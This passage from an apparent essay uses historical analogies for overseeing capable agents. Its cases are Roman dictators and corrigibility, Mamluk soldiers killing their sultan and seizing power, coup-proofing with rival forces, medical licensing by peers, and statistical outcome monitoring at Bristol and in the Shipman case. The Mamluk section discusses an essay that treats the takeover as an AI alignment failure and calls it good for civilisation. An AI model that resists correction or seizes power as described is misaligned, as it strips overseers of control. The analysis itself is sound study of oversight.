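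Even the six-month limit is in doubt. The historian Mark Wilson thinks custom obliged a dictator to resign once he had dealt with the problem, however long that took. According to *Dictator* (2022), a review of Wilson's book, some dictators stayed longer than six months. Wilson adds that Sulla would not have risked invalidating his acts by breaking a real limit. This argument is weak, because the law that appointed Sulla set no time limit and he had an army to enforce it. The review also says that only one dictator in 66 cases tried to stay beyond his mandate. This was probably Lucius Manlius, whose job in 363 BC was to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall. He started raising troops for a war instead, and the tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, forced him to resign.

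### What Cincinnatus proves

The most famous dictator is Cincinnatus. In the traditional story, messengers found him ploughing his small farm in 458 BC and told him that an enemy had trapped a Roman army. He rescued it, resigned after about fifteen days and went back to his plough. The best-known version is Livy's, written more than four centuries later. Historians generally doubt the story of the plough and the details of the campaign, though Cincinnatus may well have existed.

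Devereaux points out that other dictators resigned too, and that only the speed of Cincinnatus's resignation was unusual. Cincinnatus, or perhaps a relative, became dictator again in 439 BC and stepped down after 21 days. During that term, his deputy killed Spurius Maelius, a rich man who had been handing out grain and whom the authorities accused of plotting to become king. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, another late historian, preserves an older version in which there was no dictator.

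Devereaux's explanation for why dictators gave up power would hold even for fairly ambitious men, whereas the legend credits one man's virtue. The other magistrates stayed in office and did not have to cooperate with a dictator who overstayed. He could not make laws without a citizens' vote, and by the third century the tribunes had strong powers to block him. His soldiers were citizens serving in a militia, so he would have had only a few months to persuade them to abolish their own assemblies. Resigning early also earned him a reputation that helped him later.

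The capability gap between the dictator and the Senate was also small. Many senators had commanded armies, so they could tell whether a war was over without asking him.

Rost calls the dictatorship the closest historical analogue to *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown even when it has an incentive to resist. In his account, the dictator could have resisted but accepted limits voluntarily. If Devereaux is right, most dictators could not have resisted for long. Their record then shows that people usually give back power they have little chance of keeping, which is much less reassuring. Rost himself says the arrangement depended on a modest capability advantage, a community that expected the dictator to step down, and real consequences if he refused.

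### Sulla and Caesar

The Romans appointed no dictators for almost 120 years after 202 BC. Their wars had moved overseas, and the Senate found it easier to extend the commands of existing magistrates. As a side effect, soldiers could spend years under the same general.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla had been leading troops in Italy for three years when his opponents took away his next command in 88 BC, and he responded by marching his army on Rome. He led that army in the east for several years, returned in 83 and won a civil war. His men had a practical reason to stay loyal, since their service might look like a crime if he lost. Sulla became dictator in 82 through a law that he made an official propose, although the official's only job was to arrange elections. He summoned the Senate while his soldiers were killing thousands of prisoners nearby, and the voters knew what he expected of them.

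Julius Caesar followed much the same route in 49 BC, after eight years in command in Gaul. The old and new dictatorships had little in common:

| | Dictators before 202 BC | Sulla, from 82 BC | Caesar, from 49 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By a consul, usually on the Senate's advice | By a law passed under threat | By a law that an ally proposed |
| Time limit | End of the task, or perhaps six months | None | Several renewals, then for life |
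| New laws | Only with a vote of the citizens | By decree | By decree |
| Tribunes | Could obstruct him | Could not obstruct him | Faced threats of violence |
| Army | Under him for a few months | Under him for more than five years | Largely under him since the 50s BC |

Devereaux treats Sulla's dictatorship as a new office with an old name. Wilson is kinder to Sulla, who resigned after rewriting the constitution, and puts more blame on Caesar for breaking the trust the office depended on. But after Sulla resigned, other generals still remembered that an army had taken Rome. Sulla also required consuls to stay in Italy, which made the Senate more dependent on long special commands abroad. Caesar had himself made dictator for life in February 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him a month later.

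Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome as ordinary commanders and became dictators afterwards, so the title does not explain how they took power. Talent does not explain much either. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for AI disasters, presents Caesar as an unusually capable strategist whom his contemporaries could not match. But Scipio Africanus, who defeated Hannibal in 202 BC, was arguably just as good a general. He too held commands for most of a decade, though not over the same army throughout. When political enemies attacked him in the 180s, he retired to his country estate.

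Scipio's case suggests that long commands weren't enough by themselves. Devereaux also stresses the Roman elite's willingness to compromise, which had largely disappeared by Caesar's time. Scipio's career ended when he lost a political fight. By Caesar's time, Sulla and his enemies had murdered many of their opponents, so the losers of later disputes had much more reason to fight.

### Soldiers without families

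Roman generals won their soldiers' loyalty over years of campaigning. Muslim rulers from the ninth century onward tried to create it in advance by buying boys and training them as soldiers. These soldiers were called *mamluks*, from the Arabic for "owned". In Egypt most of them were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, whom slave traders had taken far from their families.

A mamluk entered the barracks as a boy, with no relatives or local allies there. He converted to Islam, learned Arabic and trained for years as a cavalryman. His master then freed him and gave him a post and an income from land. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a 2025 essay, describes two safeguards in this system. A mamluk's sons were born free Muslims and could not become mamluks, and his land returned to the state when he died. He could therefore grow rich in the sultan's service without founding a family that might challenge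 the sultan's own.

Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, had good reason to trust his mamluks. They had stayed with him during a family war the year before, when most of his troops deserted. As sultan he bought about a thousand more and housed them on an island in the Nile, and people called them the Bahriyya, from the Arabic word for the river. But he also had reason for caution, because in 861 Turkish guards in Iraq had murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years the soldiers killed or overthrew several of his successors.

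### The killing of Turanshah

Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army in June 1249 and quickly took the port of Damietta. Al-Salih was already very ill and died in November at his camp in Mansura. His wife Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death with the help of a eunuch official and the army's commander. They kept issuing orders in his name so that the army would not fall apart before his son Turanshah arrived from what is now southeastern Turkey.

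This was hidden information on a large scale, though the people who hid it seem to have wanted to save the dynasty. In February 1250 the Bahriyya led the counterattack that destroyed the French vanguard inside Mansura. Turanshah reached the camp later that month, and in April his forces captured Louis.

Turanshah then gave important posts to followers he had brought with him and threatened his father's senior officers. Chroniclers say he got drunk one night and sliced the tops off candles with his sword, saying he would do the same to the Bahriyya. Some of these writers lived under Mamluk rule and had reason to make him look bad. But his appointments alone would have alarmed men who depended on the sultan for their income. On 2 May, about ten weeks after he arrived in the camp, a group of mamluks attacked him at a banquet and killed him beside the Nile.

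The officers made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then replaced her with Aybak, a fellow officer, and installed a child from the old dynasty as nominal sultan. *Today in Middle Eastern history* (2017) describes a messy changeover that lasted about ten years. Aybak bought his own mamluks and had them murder the leader of the Bahriyya in 1254, after which many of its other members fled to Syria. In 1260 the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. Baybars, a Bahri officer, helped murder the victorious sultan on the way home and took the throne.

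### Loyal to one man

A mamluk was loyal to the master who had bought, raised and freed him, and to the comrades who had gone through the same barracks. Turanshah had done none of this for the Bahriyya, his father's mamluks, and he had followers of his own who wanted their jobs. If he kept the Bahriyya, he would depend on them, and if he did not, he had to get rid of them before they could act.

Al-Salih's troops had been loyal to him in defeat and victory, but he was paying and promoting them the whole time, so he could not have learned much from their behaviour about whether they would be loyal to his son, Turanshah. Turanshah also could not credibly threaten to punish them, since they were the best troops he had.

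The Mamluks had the same trouble with their own heirs. Baybars died in 1277, and within about two years his officers had forced out his son and put Qalawun, another former member of the Bahriyya, on the throne. *al-Mamluk Takeover* counts 47 sultans in the regime's 267 years, an average of 5.7 years each. New sultans usually replaced their predecessor's senior men with their own. Qalawun's descendants held the throne for most of the following century, often as figureheads, so the essay goes too far in saying that this turnover stopped any family from establishing a dynasty.

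The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517 and ended the sultanate, but the Mamluk elite remained powerful there. Muhammad Ali, the Ottoman governor, had many of its leaders massacred in the Cairo citadel in 1811.

### A medieval AI takeover?

*al-Mamluk Takeover* presents this history, half jokingly, as a failure of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The Ayyubids, al-Salih's dynasty, trained capable servants to be loyal. The servants accumulated responsibilities, seized power during a crisis, and then took over the buying and training of new mamluks. The essay compares this last step to AI systems that could copy and improve themselves. It also argues that a takeover does not require superhuman intelligence, because the Mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and act together when it mattered.

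The comparison is a useful warning that loyalty during training may not last. But the essay also says that the Ayyubids took no precautions, although it has already described two. Those precautions stopped individual mamluks from leaving power to their sons, but did nothing to stop a group of living officers from acting together.

A more basic objection is that mamluks were people. They had human needs and fears before anyone trained them, and slave traders had given them many reasons for resentment. Calling Turanshah's death an alignment failure also judges it from the owner's point of view. A comment on *At the end of the day my slaves are just a tool*, a satire in the voice of a Babylonian slave owner, makes a related point about comparing slaves with AI. Slaves' goals came from innate drives and a human upbringing, whereas developers train AI systems by having them predict text and then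 rewarding some kinds of behaviour. The systems might therefore turn against people in quite different circumstances, or never do so.

I think — a historian might say — resentment of slavery explains less here than it seems to.

The Mamluks who killed Turanshah were already free, and once in power they kept buying enslaved boys. They killed him because, as the new sultan, he threatened their posts and perhaps their lives. Their case cannot show whether an AI system would try to protect its position in a similar way.

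The essay ends by suggesting that the takeover was good for civilisation, since the Mamluks stopped the Mongols and made Cairo one of the great cities of the medieval world. It quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought God had sent them to rescue Islam. He was hardly neutral, because a Mamluk sultan had appointed him a senior judge in Cairo. The Mamluks depended on Egypt's farmers for food and its merchants for taxes, so they had a reason to keep the country prosperous, which rulers who did not need their subjects would lack.

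### Rival forces

Al-Salih had concentrated his best soldiers in a single corps. Many modern rulers instead use *counterbalancing*, keeping rival forces, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, so that no single force can seize power.

Coups succeed often enough to make counterbalancing worth trying. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested counterbalancing using sixteen case studies and new data that tracked countries' security forces over time. The full data set she later published covers about 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010.

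She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. This may be because plotters find it harder to coordinate several forces, or because members of a rival force fight back, expecting to lose their jobs if the army takes over. Her evidence mainly supports the second explanation. In Kenya in 1982, for example, the army and a paramilitary police unit put down a revolt by members of the air force.

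But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that the strategy works but has a real drawback. Regular soldiers resent a new rival that takes money and status from them. Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah built a well-equipped guard regiment in the 1960s, and resentful army officers overthrew him in 1966 after a short fight with the guard.

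A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a ruler might still accept the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the ruler has an annual 5 percent chance of losing power. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The chance of losing power rises to 6 percent that year, then falls to 3 percent in each later year. Over five years, the guard lowers the chance of a successful coup from about 23 percent to 17 percent. However, a ruler who is already in trouble may not survive the first year.

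The statistical finding does not fully establish that new forces provoke coups. Rulers tend to create such forces when they already fear the army, so some of the coup attempts might have happened anyway. Turanshah fits the pattern, since he promoted his own followers over the Bahriyya and died within weeks, but his threats may have mattered as much as his appointments.

Rival forces can also turn a quick coup into a long war. Summarizing her book in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says that coup attempts are more likely to escalate into civil war when a country has several security forces. Rome is an old example. In 49 BC the Senate relied on Pompey, another experienced general, to stop Caesar. Pompey resisted, and the fighting spread from Italy to Spain, Greece and Africa and lasted four years.

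## Medical licensing: a profession that judges its own members

Governments mostly let doctors decide who may practise medicine and who must stop, so the judges are colleagues of the people they judge. The danger is that a bad doctor goes on harming patients who cannot tell that their care is bad. By contrast, a ruler who fears that his army will seize power can raise a second force to resist it.

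### Why patients have to trust doctors

Arrow worked on this problem in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), two decades before he used the doctor as his example of hidden action. He pointed out that in medicine the product and the work of producing it are the same thing, so a customer cannot test it before consuming it. The same is true of a haircut, but people have enough haircuts to learn which barbers to avoid. Few people have the same serious illness often enough to learn about doctors this way, and recovery is as unpredictable as falling ill.

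Suppose that 80 percent of patients with some serious illness recover under a good doctor and 60 percent under a poor one. A patient thinks her doctor is equally likely to be either, and then she recovers. She should raise the chance that he is good from 50 percent to only 57, so even after the treatment she knows very little about its quality.

Patients lack a good idea of what a treatment will do for them. Car buyers have a fairly good idea of what a car will do for them, even though they also know less than the manufacturer about how it is made. A second opinion gives patients some protection, but it costs money.

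Arrow's ideal remedy was insurance that paid out whenever treatment failed. A patient with such a policy would in effect pay by results, and would not need to care how much more the doctor knew. Since hardly anyone can buy it, he argued, trust, codes of conduct and licences developed as substitutes. By custom, doctors in his day did not advertise or compete openly on price, and they were supposed to ignore their own income when recommending further treatment. Arrow thought such customs worked as signals, because a doctor who visibly passes up profit gives patients some reason to believe that he is not exploiting them in ways they cannot see. But a careless doctor can follow the visible customs too. The customs also make care more expensive, because a doctor who chooses a cheaper treatment risks looking as if he has let the patient down.

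Arrow wrote that the state can exclude unqualified people from an occupation like this, certify the qualified and let customers choose, or do nothing. Existing doctors gain from exclusion, and the economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets had argued that restricted entry could explain their high incomes. Arrow replied that doctors could not have obtained the restrictions without public pressure, which must have had deeper causes. Both explanations can be true, since the public may want a guarantee of quality and doctors may profit from supplying it.

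### How doctors got the monopoly

In late nineteenth-century America, some medical schools sold degrees, according to Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024). Reeves was one of the West Virginians who helped change this. A state law of 1882 required anyone practising medicine there to have a certificate from the state board of health. Applicants could qualify by holding a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, having practised continuously in the state for ten years before March 1881, or passing the board's examination.

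Frank Dent had practised in the town of Newburg since 1876 and made a good living. His diploma came from a college of "eclectic" medicine in Cincinnati. Eclectic practitioners relied heavily on plant remedies and competed with orthodox doctors. The board members for his district decided that the college was not reputable. Dent kept practising without a certificate, and a court fined him $50.

Dent appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the law in *Dent v. West Virginia* in 1889. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so people have to rely on a licence from a body that can. Arrow made a similar argument 74 years later. The Court also noted that Dent had never taken the examination, and that the state's courts could correct a board that treated an applicant unfairly.

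The ten-year rule is hard to defend as a check on quality. A man with no training could keep practising if he had started early enough, while Dent, with a diploma and six years of experience, could not. But the rule probably made the law easier to pass, since it exempted the established doctors who might have fought it.

Britain chose a policy closer to Arrow's second. The Medical Act of 1858 set up the body now called the General Medical Council (GMC) to keep a register of qualified doctors and oversee their education. Unregistered people could still treat the sick, but they could not claim to be registered or hold most public medical posts. The GMC, whose members were all doctors until 1926, could strike a doctor off the register for "infamous conduct in any professional respect".

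The value of a medical diploma depends on the school that grants it. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training, published a survey of all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. The Carnegie Foundation paid for it, with encouragement from the American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation. Flexner later recalled visiting a college in Des Moines where the doors marked "anatomy" and "physiology" were locked. He said he was satisfied, left, then came back alone and paid the janitor to open them. The rooms held little more than desks and blackboards. Flexner could not have written a physiology examination, but he could check things that anyone can count, as Lincoln did with McClellan's troop returns.

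He recommended closing most of the schools. The number in the United States fell from about 160 in 1906 to 95 in 1915, although about 30 had closed before his report appeared. State boards increasingly turned away graduates of schools that the AMA rated poorly, which gave the profession control of training as well as entry. Five of the seven Black medical schools closed, which limited the supply of Black doctors for decades.

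### From the examination to the register

Early American laws on midwives show how a licence works, because many set out the requirements plainly. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) collects the laws for 1900 to 1940.

Licensing usually starts with an examination. Wisconsin's had twelve questions, including how to tell during labour whether the baby is in a normal position. Only someone who knows obstetrics can write or mark such a paper, but a lay overseer can check that all candidates face the same questions and that the profession does not raise the pass mark to limit competition.

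An examination cannot show what a candidate will do when a birth goes wrong, so supervised practice comes next. From 1907, New York City required midwives to attend at least twenty deliveries under a doctor's supervision. This lets the overseer see, for a short time, conduct that is normally hidden. The supervisor has to be an expert, because a lay observer could watch all twenty deliveries and miss the mistakes.

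A licence limits what its holder may do. In several states midwives could not use forceps or give drugs, and in New Jersey and Washington they had to send for a doctor if labour became abnormal. Such limits keep people to tasks they have been tested on. Doctors' licences are much broader. Arrow noted that an all-or-nothing licence guarantees too little about difficult specialist work and excludes less trained people from simple tasks they could do well. Practitioners know best which tasks are dangerous, but they gain by keeping rivals out, so somebody outside the profession should approve the limits.

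Within those limits, the doctor has a duty to put the patient first, even when the patient would never find out. Lay people can recognise many breaches of this duty, such as taking a bribe from a drug company or forging a record, but only another surgeon can judge whether a surgeon should have operated.

After licensing a doctor, most boards wait for complaints. Patients notice pain, delay and rudeness but often can't tell when a diagnosis has been missed, so boards also need complaints from colleagues. A lay official should have a say in whether a complaint goes forward, because doctors may be tempted to drop complaints against other doctors. Doctors then have to assess the clinical evidence.

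The last resort is to strike the doctor off the medical register. Fellow doctors can judge how far someone fell below the usual standard, but lay members are at least as well placed to decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is not a medical question. Courts can check that the doctor knew the charges and had a chance to reply, which is all the Supreme Court required in the case of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook.

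The economist Reuben Kessel pointed out to Arrow that licences guarantee training but not good performance in later years, as medicine changes. Field had already written in 1889 that a state could require doctors to learn new methods to keep practising. But Britain began regular checks on all its doctors, called revalidation, only in 2012.

### Did licensing make patients safer?

The midwife laws are also the best evidence that licensing can save lives. Most American women then gave birth at home, with one doctor or midwife in charge, so a death can say something about that person's skill. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require licences for midwives, at different times, and for 18 of them Anderson and colleagues had death records from before and after. They estimated an equation that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

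$$\ln M_{st} = \beta L_{st} + \gamma X_{st} + v_s + w_t + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $M_{st}$ is the number of mothers who died per 100,000 births in state $s$ and year $t$, and $L_{st}$ is 1 if the state required a licence and 0 if not. $X_{st}$ covers other influences, such as the number of doctors. $v_s$ removes lasting differences between states, $w_t$ removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is what remains unexplained. Without $X_{st}$, the estimate of $\beta$ is −0.076, or a fall in deaths of about 7 percent, and adding $X_{st}$ barely changes it.

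Maternal deaths averaged 648 per 100,000 births, and licensing midwives prevented around 44 of them. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same and only their patients benefited, licensing reduced those women's risk of death by about 18 percent.

The researchers found no fall in deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unconnected with childbirth, which should also have killed fewer people if the states that licensed midwives had been teaching everyone about antiseptics. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid deaths from puerperal fever, an infection that was the largest single cause of death in childbirth, by writing "peritonitis" on the certificate. Fear of losing a licence might have led midwives to blame more deaths on something other than childbirth, but deaths from the causes they were likely to record instead did not rise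 after licensing.

Even the loosest laws, which required only basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, were associated with a fall of about 5 percent. States that added an examination did no better. States that required a midwifery diploma seemed to do considerably better, but the difference could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from cheap lessons in washing hands and knowing when to call for help.

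Evidence on stricter rules in occupations that states already license is much less favourable. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of new Air Force recruits by the economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle. Recruits from states with strict rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work seemed to cost more in those states. Kleiner and other colleagues found that stopping nurse practitioners from prescribing certain drugs raised the price of children's check-ups without reducing infant deaths. Another group found no benefit to babies from requiring nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision.

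Licensing a new group of practitioners can also widen choice. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses. The study found little evidence of any effect on health.

These results fit together reasonably well. A first licence removes the most dangerous practitioners from an unregulated market and gives the rest some training. A stricter rule in a market that already has licences mainly excludes fairly competent people and makes the service more expensive. But infant deaths are now rare in rich countries, so studies that rely on them could easily miss smaller improvements in care.

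### Colleagues who stay silent

The sociologist Eliot Freidson made the best-known case against professional self-regulation in *Profession of Medicine* (1970). Doctors justify their freedom from outside control by arguing that outsiders cannot judge their work, that most doctors need no supervision, and that the profession will deal with the few who do. Freidson largely accepted that outsiders cannot judge technical work, but he thought the profession failed to deal with those few. In a group practice he studied, doctors who distrusted a colleague's work rarely took formal action. They spoke to him privately or stopped sending him patients, which protected their own patients but left him free to treat others.

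The doctors in that practice had the information that Arrow's patients lack, but they kept it to themselves. Under Feaver's condition for when generals obey, judgment by peers makes bad work more likely to be detected but less likely to be punished, because doctors depend on one another for patients and each knows he may be the next to make a mistake.

Freidson also thought the profession claimed too much authority. Doctors may have to decide whether a colleague performed an operation properly, but it doesn't follow that they should decide what it costs or who else may treat patients. For much the same reason, Estlund objects to the expert who wants to be boss.

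Disciplinary records offer some support for Freidson. The consumer group Public Citizen counts actions that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise. Its *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* assumes that doctors are about equally likely to be incompetent or dishonest in every state, and so attributes differences in these rates to the boards. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*, the rate ranges from 0.17 actions per 1,000 licensed doctors in Indiana to 1.82 in Ohio.

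Public Citizen's assumption cannot be exactly right, but it is hard to believe that Ohio's doctors are ten times worse than Indiana's. But boards can be inactive for reasons other than loyalty to fellow doctors. Robert Oshel, who helped write the rankings, told The Hospitalist that the differences reflect uneven enforcement, domination of the boards by doctors, and inadequate budgets. Only the second is Freidson's complaint. A board without investigators would discipline few doctors even if none of its members were doctors. An earlier edition of the ranking, as reported by Connecticut Public (2021), described boards that were short of staff and money, waited for complaints instead of looking for problems, and had little oversight from state officials or legislators.

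Nobody knows how many doctors deserve punishment, so the right rate is also unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* gave an older national rate of 3.05 per 1,000 doctors for 2009, down from a peak of 3.72 in 2004. Those figures came from a different source, so they cannot show that boards have since become more lenient.

### Lay members and state supervision

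One reply to Freidson is to put outsiders on the bodies that judge doctors. Since 2009, the GMC has had equal numbers of doctors and lay members, and doctors no longer elect any of them. This followed failures of peer discipline in the 1990s that had damaged trust in the GMC. In the United States, *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021* (2023), a summary of Public Citizen's work by the federal health agency AHRQ, lists putting patients on review boards among the suggested improvements. Lay members can ask why a complaint went no further, and they have no career in medicine to protect. But they depend on the doctors on these bodies to explain the clinical evidence.

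A member of a licensing board can also have very little influence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes a board of six practising dentists and one dental hygienist, all elected by their own professions, and one consumer appointed by the governor. Dentists in the state had been making substantial money from whitening teeth. Around 2003, non-dentists began offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. A dentist on the board led the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer took part.

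The board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. The board also urged shopping malls to consider expelling the whiteners. State law did not say that whitening was dentistry. An independent commission would have reviewed a formal rule saying so, but the board avoided that review by sending letters instead. The letters drove the non-dentists out of the market.

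The FTC charged the board with breaking competition law. States are largely immune from that law, and the board claimed immunity too because it was a state agency. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by practitioners is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. Having that power without using it is not enough, and the supervisor cannot be an active competitor in the same market. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the Court's opinion, was concerned that people in the dentists' position can easily confuse their own interests with the public's, though he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

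Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency, and that states were already letting practitioners run such boards when Congress passed the competition law in 1890. That is true, and *Dent* involved one such board. But their long history does not show that they served the public well, and economists had criticized them for decades.

The ruling deals with only half of Freidson's complaint. Competition law is useful against a board that drives out cheaper rivals, but it does little about one that ignores an incompetent member. A supervisor who is not a dentist also needs evidence about what is safe. There was plenty in this case, and the FTC found that whitening by non-dentists was a safe cosmetic procedure. To judge the safety of a new kind of jaw surgery, though, the supervisor would probably have to ask dentists.

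### Examiners as able as the examined

Judges, legislators and lay members can oversee doctors because other doctors can tell them what a good doctor would have done. The state has far less expertise than a surgeon, but another surgeon usually has about as much. Examiners once passed similar examinations themselves, and a panel of surgeons can read an accused colleague's notes and follow what he did. Lay members can then question the panel, and if the surgeons disagree, the lay members know that the answer is not obvious.

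Oversight by equally able doctors does not protect patients from a mistake that the whole profession shares. Early in the twentieth century, American doctors blamed midwives for puerperal fever. But according to Anderson and colleagues, studies at the time found that mothers died more often under doctors than under trained midwives. Doctors were more likely to carry infection from other patients, though they may also have attended more of the difficult births. A board of doctors was unlikely to discipline anyone for practising as its own members did. Arrow suspected that doctors had once known little more than their patients, and noted that patients trusted them because both believed that doctors knew more.

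Licensing by peers is also difficult when a practitioner is far ahead of every possible examiner. When a surgeon invents an operation, colleagues can at first judge only the parts that resemble what they already do. This is manageable in medicine because other surgeons can learn the operation within a few years and then examine the next person who wants to perform it. Some proposals to license AI systems might eventually require licensing a system that no examiner could catch up with. Its licence would show only that it had passed the tests its examiners were able to set and mark.

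## Bristol and Shipman: detecting bad doctors from death rates

In the 1990s, doctors in two parts of England had good reason to suspect that a colleague's patients were dying too often. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the patients were babies having heart surgery. In Hyde, near Manchester, a family doctor was murdering his patients, most of them elderly women. Some colleagues spoke up, so Freidson's complaint about silent doctors only partly fits, but the people they told did not stop the deaths. A fairly simple calculation, which takes no medical training to follow, might have worked better in both places.

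### The Bristol heart surgeons

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, in 1990 with concerns about children's heart surgery. He then collected figures on deaths and showed them to a growing number of colleagues. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001), nobody told him he was wrong to do this, and the people he spoke to told him to verify his figures and discuss them with colleagues, including the ones whose work worried him. Professor Farndon, a senior colleague, said in evidence quoted in the report's *Annex A* that he had advised Bolsin to get everyone to agree the data and then compare them with a benchmark.

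That advice, though sensible for someone writing a research paper, was a poor way to protect patients because the surgeons under suspicion could delay the case against them by disputing the numbers. One of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the hospital trust's medical director.

Between 1991 and 1995, babies under one who had open-heart surgery at Bristol probably died at about twice the English rate, which amounts to 30 to 35 more deaths than a typical unit would have had. Spiegelhalter (1999), a Cambridge statistician, compared Bristol with other specialist centres for the Bristol inquiry. The inquiry found that the gap could not be explained by a sicker mix of patients, as some of the Bristol doctors had claimed.

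By 1990 the doctors had their own figures, which compared badly with those of other hospitals. They misread this evidence, taking comfort from an unusually good year and expecting to improve with practice. The inquiry called them dedicated and well-motivated, so they were probably not hiding a problem they recognised.

Nobody outside the hospital corrected them. The national advisory group for specialist services thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was checking quality, while the College thought the advisory group or the hospital was. In January 1995 the Bristol staff met to discuss whether to operate on eighteen-month-old Joshua Loveday. Bolsin argued against it, his colleagues went ahead, and the boy died. The hospital formally stopped such operations that year until a new surgeon arrived.

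### Harold Shipman

The General Medical Council (GMC) first learned of Shipman in the 1970s, after he was convicted of forging prescriptions to feed his addiction to the opioid pethidine. The GMC let him keep practising. He killed patients, usually in their own homes, by injecting them with diamorphine, the medical form of heroin. *Shipman murdered more than 200 patients, inquiry finds* (Dyer) reported that the public inquiry under Dame Janet Smith, a High Court judge, first counted at least 215 victims and had a "real suspicion" about another 45. According to The National Archives, her final estimate was about 250 victims between 1971 and 1998, of whom she could identify 218.

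By March 1998, Shipman had been killing patients for more than two decades. That month Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a nearby practice, told the coroner that too many of his patients were dying. A local undertaker had noticed the pattern too. The police investigated and closed the case on 17 April. The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* says he killed three more patients before his arrest. The last was Kathleen Grundy, whose will he had forged. He was caught because the forgery was so poor that her daughter, a solicitor, recognised it.

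*The path to safer patients* reports that Smith rejected any suggestion that better procedures at the GMC would have prevented Shipman's later crimes. Few people would have complained to the GMC, since his victims were dead and their families mostly thought he had been kind.

### Scoring each operation

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, reanalysed the Bristol and Shipman deaths using a kind of test that statisticians developed for weapons factories in the Second World War. The test is a form of outcome monitoring, which means judging an agent by recorded results without judging each decision.

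Before each operation, a statistical model estimates the patient's risk of death, $p$, from things like age and diagnosis. The overseer also chooses $R$, the rise in the odds of death that would be worth catching. A common choice is 2, or doubled odds. Each patient then adds one of two scores to a running total:

$$\text{death: } \log\frac{R}{1-p+Rp} \qquad\qquad \text{survival: } \log\frac{1}{1-p+Rp}$$

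If a surgeon's odds of losing a patient are $R$ times what they should be, the chance of death rises from $p$ to $Rp/(1-p+Rp)$. A death is therefore $R/(1-p+Rp)$ times as likely if something is wrong as if all is well, and a survival is $1/(1-p+Rp)$ times as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into scores that the overseer can add up instead of multiplying.

Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and $R$ is 2. A death adds 0.60 and a survival takes off 0.10, so one death outweighs about six survivals. A surgeon who performs as expected loses one patient in ten, and the total drifts downwards by about 0.026 per operation. If the odds have really doubled, 18 percent of patients die and the total climbs by 0.0307 per operation. With the alarm at 4.6, that takes about 150 operations on average. (The figure 4.6 is the logarithm of 99, so at that point the results are 99 times as likely if the odds have doubled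 as if they are normal.)

The same arithmetic for other kinds of surgery gives:

| Expected risk of death | Added for a death | Taken off for a survival | Average operations before the alarm, if the odds have doubled | Extra deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.05 | 270 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 150 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.41 | 80 | 14 |

Where deaths are common, the alarm goes off after far fewer operations, but still only after about a dozen extra deaths, as the last column shows. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3 would cut this to about eight when the risk of death is 10 percent, but it would also flag more surgeons who had done nothing wrong.

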